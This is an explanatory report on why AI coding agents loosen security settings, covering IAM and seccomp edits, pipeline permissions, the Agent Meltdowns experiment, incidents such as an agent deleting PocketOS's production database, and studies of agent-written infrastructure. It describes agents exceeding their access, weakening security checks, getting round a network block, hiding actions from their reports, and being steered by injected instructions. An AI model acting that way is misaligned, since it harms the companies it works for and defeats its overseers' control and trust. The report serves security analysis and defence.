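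Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the image-shrinking code and runs commands as the service. Under the original statement, the intruder can't list the bucket, but they can read any image whose name they know or can find in the service's data. They can also overwrite images. If the bucket keeps old versions, the company can restore overwritten images, because the intruder has no permission to delete versions.

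The narrow fix also lets the intruder write files into the `profiles` folder, which is a real but small drawback. The intruder could replace genuine profiles with false ones, or plant a file that exploits the program an engineer uses to open it.

The agent's statement lets the intruder list the company's buckets and read their contents, except for objects whose encryption keys the role may not use. They can also delete objects along with their old versions. The statement contains no `iam:` action, but `s3:*` includes `s3:PutBucketPolicy`, which lets the intruder write a bucket policy that grants access to their own account. That access remains after the company repairs the role.

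### Why narrow policies are hard to write

The refusal in the thumbnail example included both the missing action and the object, so the fix was short. Writing a whole policy in advance is much harder. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) counts over 20,000 distinct IAM actions across more than 400 AWS services. Whoever writes a policy must know the exact action each call in the program requires, the ARN format of each resource and any conditions.

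Some of the permissions a program needs do not match any call in its code. If a bucket encrypts its objects with a key from KMS, AWS's key management service, a program that calls `s3:PutObject` also needs `kms:GenerateDataKey`, because S3 requests a key from KMS on the caller's behalf. The application code contains no KMS call, and the encryption setting may be in a different file or repository. These dependencies can also extend through several services, with one calling another that calls a third.

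AWS offers 1,473 ready-made "managed" policies as a starting point and advises users to narrow them over time. According to Filieri and colleagues, developers often attach full administrator access or a statement with asterisks in both fields instead of choosing among these policies, then put off narrowing the access indefinitely.

Language models can write IAM policies that grant too little access as well as too much. Filieri and colleagues saw them leave out required permissions, restrict access to resource names that did not exist and invent condition keys such as `redshift-data:DbName`. All three errors cause requests to be refused, and the obvious fix for an agent that is repeatedly refused is to use a wildcard.

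### Deriving a policy from the code

AWS launched IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source tool, at re:Invent 2025. It works out the permissions a program needs by static analysis, reading the code without running it. It supports Python, Java, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People can run it from the command line, and coding agents can call it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The same input produces the same policy as long as AWS's reference data doesn't change.

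The tool first searches the source for calls to AWS's programming libraries. Of the 14,283 operation names, 1,257 belong to more than one service, so a method's name alone may not identify the service. For Python code, the tool compares the call's arguments with each candidate service's definition of the operation. For example, S3 and a video storage service both define `PutObject`, but only S3's version takes `Bucket` and `Key`.

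In the next phase, the tool looks up each operation in a map of calls that services make on a user's behalf. The map links `s3:PutObject` to `kms:GenerateDataKey`, for example, so the tool adds `kms:GenerateDataKey` to its list with a condition that the request must come through S3. It then looks up the calls that the added operation triggers, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. The tool gets the IAM actions and ARN formats for each operation on the list from AWS's Service Authorization Reference.

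Finally, the tool merges compatible statements. It keeps two statements separate if one covers a broader set of resources, because merging them would extend the narrower statement's actions to all of those resources. Each action has an explanation that traces it to a line of code or a chain of service calls, so a reviewer can see why the permission is there.

For the thumbnail endpoint, this method would find the upload and allow `s3:PutObject`. In the paper's worked example, the result for such a call also includes related actions for tags, retention and access control lists, and covers every object in every bucket. This is far narrower than `s3:*` because it doesn't allow reading or deletion, but an intruder could still overwrite the company's other files. The service also needs the folder name, which someone has to supply.

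Since August 2026 the tool has also accepted a Terraform plan, a file listing the changes Terraform would make to a company's cloud resources. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), the policy it generates covers creating, reading, updating and deleting the resources in that plan, with specific ARNs "when possible". This policy is for whoever deploys the infrastructure, not for the application that runs on it. If the plan creates roles, the deployer needs permission to create them and write their policies, so even an accurate policy may contain some of the most powerful actions in AWS. A separate feature fills in names that the application code alone doesn't reveal by matching calls in the code with Terraform's resource definitions.

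### What the paper measured

Filieri and colleagues, who all work at AWS, tested the tool on ten small programs, each written in four languages. They found a minimal policy for each by removing actions until the program failed. Nine programs ran with the tool's policies. The tenth failed because the dependency map lacked an entry for Redshift, a database service, which the team has since added.

They also asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 for policies, five times per case. With no advice about resources, only 25% of its policies worked, largely because it left placeholders in the resource names. When the prompt told it to use a wildcard if unsure, 90% worked. Adding unrelated project files, which a coding agent's context often includes, lowered these rates to 19% and 83%.

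The tool granted on average 2.2 to 4.4 times the minimum number of actions, depending on the language, while the model granted about 1.45 times the minimum. The best possible selection of managed policies granted 51 times the minimum. An earlier static tool, iamfast, averaged 0.8 times the minimum, and only one of the ten programs ran under its policies.

These ratios count only actions, not resources or conditions. The prompt that told the model to write `"Resource": "*"` produced working policies 90% of the time, and the measure didn't penalise the extra access. Such a score would leave out half of what was wrong with the thumbnail agent's edit.

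The second test used a chatbot made of many small functions on AWS. For 12 of them, the researchers replaced the live policy with a generated one and ran realistic tasks. Eleven functions worked, but the other failed in 12 of its 16 scenarios because it read its settings through a helper library that the tool doesn't analyse. With the wildcard prompt, the model's policies also passed every trial for eleven functions, but only one trial in five for the twelfth.

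The chatbot's developers had granted 1.6 times as many actions as the tool. The abstract reports this as "about 60% fewer permissions", but a ratio of 1.6 means the tool granted about 38% fewer. Most of the difference comes from one function, for which the developers granted 339 actions and the tool granted 70. Without that function, the ratio falls to about 1.2. The developers may also have allowed for tasks that the test scenarios never exercised, so some of the extra actions could be necessary.

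### What static analysis cannot infer

Programs often read a bucket's name from an environment variable at startup, and in that case the version in the paper falls back to a wildcard. The later Terraform feature can recover some names, but only if the same project defines the resources. Conditions are harder to recover because they come from a person's intention, which usually appears nowhere in the code. For example, someone may want a service to connect only from the company's network, or only during a migration.

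The tool also misses calls that a program constructs at runtime. It writes only identity-based policies, so the person or agent using it has to write any trust policies and bucket policies. It also cannot determine whether the program should make a call. If an agent mistakenly adds a deletion to the thumbnail service, static analysis will generate the permission for it.

AWS warns that a coding assistant may modify the policy while writing it into a template, so the version in the repository may differ from the one the tool generated. In AWS's example, the change improves the policy because the assistant replaces "every bucket" with the bucket it has just defined. But an assistant could also put a wildcard back. A team needs a separate comparison of the old and final files to confirm that the new one grants no more access.

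### Permissions in pipeline files

A pipeline needs its own access to download the repository, post results and sometimes publish a release. On GitHub, each job in a workflow (a pipeline file and the run it defines) receives a temporary credential called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and a `permissions` block in the file sets the token's scope. With `contents: read` the job can download the code, while `contents: write` also lets it push commits.

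GitHub applies these permissions to a whole workflow or job, so every step in the job can use them. *Granite* (2025), which proposes stricter enforcement, gives the example of a job with `pull-requests: write`. One of the job's three steps runs `tj-actions/changed-files`, third-party code that lists changed files. That step doesn't need the permission but could use it to approve a pull request. Attackers did compromise `tj-actions/changed-files` in March 2025. In another attack that *Granite* describes, a malicious step took the job's token and used `contents: write` to commit stolen secrets to the victims' repositories.

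If a GitHub Actions workflow file has no `permissions` block, its token gets the repository's default permissions, which can include write access to most areas. If the file has a block, GitHub sets nearly every permission the block doesn't list to `none`. Adding a block that contains only `contents: read` therefore usually tightens access, and deleting that block may widen it considerably. Adding `contents: write` to an existing block also widens access.

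The permission `id-token: write` lets a pipeline job request a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the repository and branch the job is running for. Despite its name, the permission doesn't let the job write to the repository. The job sends the statement to AWS, which checks it against a role's trust policy and returns temporary credentials if it matches. This is safer than keeping a permanent AWS key in the pipeline's settings, so a pull request that adds `id-token: write` may be part of a security improvement.

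But two files now control the same access. The workflow file determines whether a job can request the statement, and a condition in the trust policy determines which jobs AWS accepts. Suppose the condition admits only the main branch of the thumbnail repository. A deployment from a test branch fails, so an agent changes the condition to a pattern that matches all the company's repositories. Anyone who can run a workflow with `id-token: write` in any of those repositories can then take on the deployment role, which often has far broader permissions than the service it deploys.

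Permission edits are a small share of pipeline maintenance. Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared successive versions of workflow files from over 47,000 popular, active repositories up to August 2025. Permission edits made up 0.45% of all changes at workflow level and 0.35% at job level. At both levels, 81.6% of these edits were additions. The most common addition at workflow level was `contents: read`, while jobs gained a wider mix, including `contents: write`, `id-token: write` and `pull-requests: write`.

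Rostami Mazrae and colleagues interpret the additions as gradual refinement towards least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. This interpretation fits `contents: read` well but is less certain for the write permissions, because the same added line can narrow a broad default or extend a narrow block, and the study doesn't report how often each happened. The study also found no conclusive effect of AI coding tools on how often workflow files change, but the frequency of changes doesn't show how much access they grant.

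### What excess scope has cost

Two incidents, at Amazon in July 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, give an idea of the damage possible when a credential can do much more than its task requires. An agent's edit to a policy file did not cause either incident.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension in Visual Studio Code. Its public repository used CodeBuild, AWS's build service, which held a token for accessing the code on GitHub. AWS (2025) explains that someone could submit a pull request and have CodeBuild automatically run its code, which would copy the build machine's memory and extract the token. An attacker did this to repositories including the one for AWS's Visual Studio Code tools.

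AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes how an attacker used a stolen, "inappropriately scoped" token to commit malicious code to the extension. The project's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to users. The code failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. With a read-only token, the attacker could only have read code that was already public. AWS replaced the credentials and released version 1.85.0 without the malicious code. It now recommends that CodeBuild users revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary".

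AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that four of its public repositories used text patterns to restrict builds to trusted account numbers. The patterns were unanchored, so a longer number could match if it contained a trusted one. Researchers found that someone could predictably obtain such a number and gain administrative permissions over the repositories.

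PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he had no warning that it could also delete production data.

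One request deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action. The token's scope is better established, since Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) also describes the token as "long-lived" and "account-scoped".

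Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API. Railway would have refused the agent's request if the token had been limited to domains.

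## Why coding agents loosen security settings

The PocketOS agent was doing routine work when it hit a credential error, and the thumbnail agent was adding a profiler when the kernel refused a system call. An agent can weaken a system while trying only to finish its task. Possible causes of weakening edits are pressure to finish, permissive examples, limits that come without a stated reason, and instructions planted by an attacker. A controlled experiment provides direct evidence on task pressure, while the evidence for the other causes is less direct.

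### Task pressure and the edit-and-test loop

A coding agent works in a loop. After an edit, the system runs builds and tests and adds any error messages to the text the model reads next. The model then revises its work and tries again, with little human input. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of security research on AI programming by Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), describes this process.

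In the thumbnail project, the first error is "Operation not permitted", which either the seccomp filter or a missing capability can cause. To find out which, the agent would have to read the container runtime's profile, check the kernel version and change one setting at a time. Instead, it can set `Unconfined`, add `SYS_ADMIN` and delete the `USER` line all at once. The profiler then works on the next run, but the agent doesn't learn which edits were needed. Since extra permissions can't make a functional test fail, later runs give it no reason to remove any.

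Refusals also tend to arrive one at a time, because a program usually stops at the first. If a feature needs *n* missing permissions and the agent adds each one only after seeing its refusal, the tests fail *n* times before they pass, compared with once if the agent responds to the first refusal with a wildcard that covers them all. The profiling endpoint lacked only one storage permission, so the narrow line would have worked as quickly as `s3:*`, but the agent couldn't be sure of that in advance.

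The same loop can produce the pipeline edit. A scanner that flags `Unconfined` fails the run, and the agent treats the finding as another error to clear. Restoring the seccomp profile would clear it, but an agent that believes the profiler needs `Unconfined` expects the profiler test to fail again. Adding `continue-on-error: true` makes the whole run pass.

### The *Agent Meltdowns* experiment

In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether ordinary errors alone lead agents into unsafe behaviour. They ran agents in a Docker container that intercepted file operations and web requests and returned simulated errors. The tasks were harmless, such as summarising a file for a meeting, and nobody planted malicious instructions.

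Four of the seven scenarios took place on the local machine: a missing file, a missing software dependency, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a file that required elevated privileges. The other three involved the web: a page that didn't exist, a page missing the requested part, and a site that refused further requests because of a rate limit. Each scenario also had a version without the error.

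The main study used two coding agents, OpenAI Codex and Claw Code, and two more general agents, Magentic-One and HAL Generalist Agent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, though not in every combination. A smaller pilot ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5 accounted for 912 of the 2,000 runs with errors.

The researchers used language models and several rounds of expert review to draw up a list of 13 unsafe behaviours from GPT-5 runs. GPT-5.4 mini then labelled the runs, recording each behaviour's severity, whether the agent had planned, attempted or completed it, and whether the agent's final answer disclosed it. On a sample of 260 behaviours, its behaviour labels matched the experts' in 96.5% of cases, and its severity ratings matched in 89.2%. The researchers call a run a meltdown if it contains at least one behaviour of medium or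 high severity. When Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled 150 meltdown runs, it found a meltdown in 82% of them, so the exact rates depend somewhat on the labelling model.

Meltdowns occurred in 1,297 of the 2,000 runs (64.9%). In 406 successful runs without errors, the same method found only two low-severity behaviours and one of medium severity. Because the tasks were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the errors caused the difference. The main study's meltdown rate varied widely with the kind of error. It was 80% when the agent lacked permission to read a file and 89% for the protected file, but only 11% for a missing dependency, perhaps because the agent can install it.

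Two of the 13 behaviours come closest to editing a security file. "Access-control mutation" means changing a protected resource's permissions or ownership, making a readable copy of it, or attempting either. "Transport security weakening" includes falling back from encrypted to unencrypted connections and switching off the certificate check that confirms a server's identity.

In 912 runs with GPT-5, Jha and colleagues counted 13 cases of changed access controls (about 1.4%) and 95 of weakened transport security (about 10.4%). Because the agent had no occasion for one behaviour or the other in most of those runs, the table compares each count with only the scenarios where that behaviour was most relevant. The table includes behaviours that the agent planned or attempted but did not complete.

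| Behaviour, GPT-5, medium or high severity | Scenarios | All four agent systems | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing access controls | two with refused permissions | 13 in 144 runs (9%) | 0 in 36 |
| Using or seeking elevated privileges | two with refused permissions | 66 in 144 (46%) | 17 in 36 (47%) |
| Advising the user to weaken or bypass a control | two with refused permissions | 64 in 144 (44%) | 19 in 36 (53%) |
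| Weakening transport security | three on the web | 95 in 624 (15%) | 5 in 156 (3%) |

Magentic-One made ten of the 13 changes to access controls and HAL made the other three. Neither coding agent made any, but neither needed to. The container let agents run commands as root through `sudo` without a password, so they could read the file without changing its permissions. Codex used or looked for this root access in almost half of its runs, and in about half it advised the user to loosen or bypass a control. A pull request falls between advice and action, because the agent writes the change but a person still has to accept it.

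The Claude Code pilot comes closest to a direct test of task pressure. Half of its 80 runs used a mode in which the agent persists until it reaches a goal set by the user. Medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 in the normal runs to 52 in the persistent ones, and completed behaviours rose from 26 to 35. With only 40 runs in each group, the difference is suggestive at best. In one persistent run, the agent found that the network was blocking a site, wrote this down and stopped. When the mode made it continue, it got around the block. It then saved the workaround in a memory file that later sessions could read, and did not mention the file in its final answer.

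More capable models weakened transport security more often. The rate rose steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest GPT-5.4 model to the largest. It also generally rose when GPT-5 had more time to reason. Changes to access controls showed no steady rise, and Jha and colleagues caution that they had few runs for models other than GPT-5. They suggest that developers have optimised agents to complete tasks without constraining how the agents recover from errors. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the models were trained.

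### From file permissions to repository files

None of the tasks involved a seccomp profile, an IAM policy, a pipeline file or a pull request. Many of the errors had no proper fix (the missing web page, for example, had never existed), whereas both refusals in the thumbnail project had narrow fixes. The experiment shows that a refusal often leads an agent to cross a boundary, but it does not show whether the agent would choose `s3:*` when one extra line would solve the problem.

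The agents' authority was also ambiguous. The user had asked for the contents of a particular file, and the machine allowed `sudo` without a password, so some people would consider it reasonable to use `sudo`. A coding agent editing a manifest is in a similar position. It has write access to the file and a request that seems to require a change, and nobody has told it whether it may loosen the restriction.

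Unreported changes are easier to find in a repository than in the test container. Across all models, 41% of the completed medium- and high-severity behaviours were missing from the agent's final report. A pull request's description can be just as incomplete, but the diff still contains every changed line.

Jha and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour. It describes various harmful and deceptive acts, which Anthropic loosely characterises as attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means.

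### Permissive examples

Models learn to write configuration from existing configuration, much of which is too permissive. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 real serverless applications, made up of small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of them, and 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that could be used to gain further privileges. Training data drawn from such files would contain broad permissions that worked and few signs that anyone later considered them a mistake.

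Published fixes also tend to be broad, because a broad setting works for more readers. Goldfuss's `SYS_ADMIN` fix, for example, also works on kernels that predate the narrower `PERFMON`. She says to remove the setting afterwards, but someone who copies only the configuration can easily miss that instruction.

But an example being common doesn't prove that models copy it. In the test by Filieri and colleagues, most of the model's policies failed until the prompt included an instruction to use a wildcard when unsure. If the model had learned a strong preference for wildcards, it should have used them without that instruction.

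Files in the repository may matter more, because the agent reads them just before it writes. If a company's billing service already has `s3:*` in its policy, an agent that copies the pattern is following local convention, and a reviewer may accept the edit for the same reason. A good test would give one agent the same failing feature to fix in two copies of a repository, one with narrow policies and one with wildcards, and compare its edits. Neither *Permissions on the Loose* nor the work by Filieri and colleagues includes such a test.

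### Limits without reasons

Seccomp profiles and IAM policies are usually JSON files, and JSON has no syntax for comments. In the five-call profile, the condition that excludes socket family 38 consists of a number and a comparison, with no mention of Copy Fail. An agent investigating why a program cannot open such a socket sees a condition that causes an error and no reason to keep it. The thumbnail policy allows access to `thumbs/images/*` but doesn't record whether someone chose that folder to protect other data or because the service had no other files.

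The reason for a security setting may be in an old pull request, an incident report or the memory of an engineer who has left. Jha, Anand and colleagues explain that a modern repository often contains more text than a model can read at once, so coding tools select the files that seem most relevant. A search for profiling is unlikely to find a two-year-old discussion of storage access. A new employee with the same problem can ask a colleague, but an agent working unattended often has nobody to ask before it opens a pull request.

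A short explanation next to each setting should prevent many weakening edits if missing reasons are their main cause, but it will help much less if the main cause is task pressure. In the protected-file scenario in *Agent Meltdowns*, the restriction was clear but its purpose wasn't, and agents using GPT-5 still used or sought elevated privileges in 44 of 72 runs. Whether explaining the restriction would have reduced that number is an open question.

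### Instructions planted by an attacker

An agent also reads text that its user did not write, such as issues filed by strangers, documentation, web pages and files in third-party packages. The model receives this text in the same form as the user's request, so if an attacker puts instructions in it, the agent may follow them as part of its task. This technique is called prompt injection. An attacker could use it to get the agent to loosen a security file, which could make a later attack possible.

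Error messages are a promising place for such instructions because agents already look there for what to do next. Jha and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which simulated malicious error messages worked against systems of several cooperating agents. Asking those agents to consider whether an action matched the user's intent did not prevent the attacks. Jha, Anand and colleagues find that most defences for AI programming tools rely on a model's judgement. But agents can weaken security settings even without an attacker. The runs in *Agent Meltdowns* contained no malicious text and still led to widespread unsafe behaviour.

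### Public cases

The strongest public case concerns a pipeline file at Nx, the company behind a build tool that programmers install several million times a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx packages that searched users' machines for credentials. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the company, traces the attack to a workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow inserted each title into a shell command without sanitizing it, so an outsider could write a title that ran as code. Its trigger also gave it the repository's own permissions, which were read and write because Nx still had an old GitHub default. The attackers used this access to steal the token for publishing packages.

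Adding the workflow was a weakening change because it let strangers run commands they couldn't run before. Strumpflohner doesn't say whether an agent wrote it. A September 1 update to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) dates the pull request to August 21 and says the contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code". A personal blog post, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, reports that the pull request carried the line "Generated with Claude Code". These two accounts make an agent's involvement likely, but neither comes from Nx, and the line doesn't show how much of the file a person wrote or changed. The team soon reverted the workflow on its main branch, but that did not fix the problem, according to the advisory text in *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV.

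A similar case at the data company Snowflake is weaker evidence about agents. On June 18, 2026, Snowflake merged a pull request that updated several pipeline files in a public repository. According to the security company Wiz (2026), the change replaced a safe way of handling issue titles with one that let any GitHub user run commands in the pipeline. Five days later, Wiz's automated tool found the flaw and used it to reach Snowflake's internal issue tracker. Snowflake repaired the file the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

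Wiz's headline calls this a "GitHub Copilot–Assisted PR", but Copilot's documented contribution was a separate fix to another file. In a correction on August 17, Wiz said it was unclear whether AI had assisted with the harmful change. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* quotes a warning that looking at a pull request's co-authors "is not enough" to determine who wrote what. The harmful change fits the problem of missing reasons whoever made it. The old code protected the pipeline, and Wiz notes that the purpose of such code can be lost if nothing enforces it.

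Published accounts of two other incidents blamed on agents do not describe an agent loosening a security file. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that changes by Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused outages after engineers let it work with minimal oversight. At PocketOS, an agent deleted data.

### The same pressure on people

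Programmers were loosening security settings long before agents could. They face the same error messages and functional tests, often under a deadline. *Permissions on the Loose* attributes the excess access it found to people managing permissions manually. Datadog Security Labs' *Case for GitHub Actions security* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations had a workflow vulnerable to script injection or dangerous triggers, the kinds of flaw behind the Nx attack. At Nx, people had left the old write permissions in place, and the company says every pull request needed a code owner's approval.

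On this view, agents loosen security settings for the same reason hurried people do, which is the incentive to clear whatever blocks the work. The evidence supports much of this argument, which implies that a team that bans agents from its security files but changes nothing else will still accumulate excess permissions. Whether agents make such edits more often than people do is a separate question that requires direct comparison.

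Even if the incentive is the same, agents change its effects because they make more edits and work faster. Barrak and colleagues found traces of agents in thousands of infrastructure pull requests in a single month, so even a low rate of weakening edits could add up to many. A person who has to research a seccomp error may give up on the feature or ask an administrator, and either outcome leaves the restriction in place. An agent can try several settings in the time it takes to write to the administrator. Attackers also wait less. At both Nx and Snowflake, someone exploited the flawed workflow within about five days after it was added.

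The third difference is that the requester may not know a setting has been loosened. A programmer who switches off a filter by hand knows that it is off and may remember to restore it. The programmer who asked for a profiling endpoint never mentioned storage permissions and may never have opened the IAM policy. Jha, Anand and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which people approve only the finished result, such as a pull request, and note that some users of these tools have little or no programming experience. Such a user can tell whether the profiler works, but doesn't know what `SYS_ADMIN` allows or that a narrower setting exists.

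## How agent-written infrastructure compares with human-written

Testing whether agents write riskier infrastructure than people do requires measuring both in the same way, but most studies measure only what machines write. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 458 requests for Terraform files from IaC-Eval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). If a file failed a syntax check, the model saw the errors and tried again, with a limit of five attempts. The researchers then ran Checkov, a scanner that checks configuration files against a fixed set of rules, and typically found five to fifteen violations per file. Roughly 70% of the violations were of low or informational severity, and none were critical.

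Raw counts like these are a poor guide to how secure a model's configurations are. CodeLlama, a small model from 2024, had the fewest violations (2,227), and GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, had the most (3,925). Models that described more cloud resources had more violations, and Checkov could not examine files it failed to parse, so a model that describes few resources or writes files Checkov can't parse can look safe.

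Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, also deployed the generated files. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure format. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, wrote templates and revised them in response to errors from AWS. The templates passed 75.3% of the Checkov rules on average, but of those with at least one applicable rule, only 8.4% passed every rule that applied.

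Much of the gap between those two percentages arises because a template must pass every rule that applies to it. If nine independent rules applied and a template had a 75.3% chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.753⁹, or about 8%. A single missing log setting is enough to fail a template, so the 8.4% doesn't mean that nine templates in ten were dangerous. It also doesn't show how people would have done on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues had a working reference template for every task, collected from AWS samples and public repositories, but they report no Checkov results for those templates.

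### A benchmark with a human baseline

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares infrastructure code written by models with templates written by humans. Its benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, contains 100 requests for infrastructure, 60 involving a single service and 40 a larger system. Shaw sent them to nine models from six vendors, some in several reasoning modes, for a total of twelve configurations. Each request was a single call asking for production-ready code, and the models had no repository to read or tools to run. This produced 1,196 files in four formats, including Terraform and Kubernetes manifests. Shaw ran three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS, which differ in what they flag) on these files and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

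The main measure is density, the number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources the file declares. Dividing by resources adjusts for longer files having more to flag, but density still depends on file size. Among the human templates, it falls from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more.

One likely reason is that many protections are resources of their own. In Terraform, for example, the block that stops public access to an S3 bucket is separate from the bucket. Suppose a file declares only a bucket and gets eight findings, a density of 8. Adding three protective resources that clear four of the findings leaves four findings on four resources, a density of 1.

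Shaw compares generated files with human files of similar size because density is lower in larger files. The human templates declare 5.31 resources on average, while the models declared about 3 in response to simple requests and about 50 in response to complex ones. A model that matched human density at every file size but wrote only single-resource files would have a density of 4.51, which is 1.7 times the human average of 2.66. If it wrote only files with twenty or more resources, its density would be less than half the human average.

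| Resources in the file | Density of generated files, relative to human files |
|---|---|
| One | 4.9 times |
| Two | 2.4 times |
| Three to five | 2.3 times |
| Six to ten | 1.8 times |
| Eleven to twenty | 2.3 times |
| Twenty or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

Shaw describes the decline as steady, although the ratio rises again between eleven and twenty resources. Across all sizes, each of the twelve configurations had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. This range is higher than five of the six ratios in the table, so single-resource files must strongly affect the overall figures. Turning on extended reasoning lowered density by about 13% on simple requests, which closes little of the gap. Shaw warns that reviewers scrutinise large changes and approve small ones with little checking, although the small files had the largest excess of findings.

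Of the 100 scenarios, 52 asked for insecure settings that the scanners flag, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. Findings on those files reveal little about what a model writes by default, because it was following instructions. Another 33 scenarios asked for a protection, and 15 described only a function. When Shaw leaves out the 52 insecure requests, every configuration still exceeds the human baseline by 2.40 to 3.87 times.

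The first version of Shaw's paper wrongly described all the prompts as purely functional. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found the error by auditing the released files, and he sorted the scenarios slightly differently from Shaw. For the functional requests alone, the density is 4.01 times the human density under Shaw's sorting and 2.50 times under Chauhan's. Those requests come closest to measuring what a model does when nobody mentions security, but Shaw concludes there are too few of them to settle the question.

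The human-written templates are also an imperfect comparison. None of the 634 was written in response to the benchmark's requests, and many are curated examples, which may be simpler or tidier than what companies run. Shaw doesn't claim to know which way this biases the result.

The program that counted resources was also less reliable for some formats than others. It found an average of 23.17 resources in the generated Terraform files but only 0.90 in the CloudFormation files and 1.15 in the Kubernetes manifests. Shaw considers the CloudFormation and Kubernetes counts too low and warns against comparing formats. Undercounting could also inflate the density in the table's single-resource row. If the program counted only one resource in a CloudFormation file that had six, the file would appear in that row with six times its true density. Comparing only Terraform files of similar size would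 avoid this problem.

The benchmark is therefore fair evidence that new files written by a model produce more scanner findings than these templates do, but how many times more is much less certain.

### What agents submit on GitHub

Barrak and colleagues studied 349,156 pull requests that people and agents opened in 49,241 public repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Each one changes files for Terraform, CloudFormation, Ansible, Puppet or Chef.

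The researchers first sorted the pull requests by who had written them. They attributed a pull request to a disclosed agent if an agent's account had opened it or its description carried an agent's signature. They then searched the commits of the rest for traces such as an agent's e-mail address or the line "Generated with Claude Code". They attributed pull requests with such traces, which were usually submitted under a developer's name, to undisclosed agents. They attributed the remaining pull requests to bots if they came from automated accounts and to humans otherwise.

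| Author | Share of pull requests | Median lines changed | Broadened permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 57.1% | 71 | 9.8% |
| Bot | 31.8% | 26 | 0.2% |
| Undisclosed agent | 8.0% | 302 | 14.2% |
| Disclosed agent | 3.1% | 247 | 9.5% |

The comparison separates bots from people because most bots only update version numbers and almost never touch permissions. Counting them as people would have made human authors look more cautious than they are. Searching for traces of undisclosed agents also matters because these agents account for most of the growth to 8,057 agent pull requests in May 2026. Disclosed agents have opened between about 700 and 1,300 infrastructure pull requests a month since June 2025. Some agents leave no trace, so their work stays in the human group, which would make the two groups look more alike.

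Barrak and colleagues used the model GPT-6 Luna to classify whether changes in 231,151 of the pull requests broadened permissions, meaning that they granted more effective access. The researchers removed any mention of agents from the text given to the model. They used a second model to label the same pull requests as a check, and a hand-coded sample to correct the final percentages for labelling errors.

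The estimate for undisclosed agents is 4.4 points above the human one, but Barrak and colleagues do not regard the difference as established, because they accept a difference only if it holds up under both their ordinary and their more conservative margins of error. The rates may still differ. The estimate for disclosed agents is slightly below the human one.

Differences in size make these percentages harder to compare, as they did Shaw's. Agent pull requests are about four times as long as human ones, so they have more room for a permission edit, and agents may broaden access less often than people per changed line. Someone deciding how many pull requests to check would still want the rate per pull request. The type of work may differ too. The estimates suggest that identities and access were the main subject of 10.8% of pull requests by undisclosed agents, 7.6% by people and 5.8% by disclosed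 agents.

A broadened permission isn't necessarily excessive either, since the thumbnail service's one-line fix would count as well as `s3:*`.

### Which agent changes need a closer look

Agents broaden permissions much more often on some jobs than on others. For the figures below, Barrak and colleagues pooled both kinds of agent and grouped the types of change by how much checking they might need.

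| Type of change | Agent pull requests that broaden permissions | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Extend: add resources to an existing module | 24.1% | targeted review |
| Migrate to another platform or tool | 12.3% | targeted review |
| Fix something broken | 11.9% | delegate |
| Create a new module or environment | 10.5% | targeted review |
| Modify settings of existing resources | 10.4% | delegate |
| Refactor without changing what runs | 2.0% | targeted review |
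| Remove resources | 1.7% | targeted review |
| Upgrade a version | 1.1% | further evidence needed |

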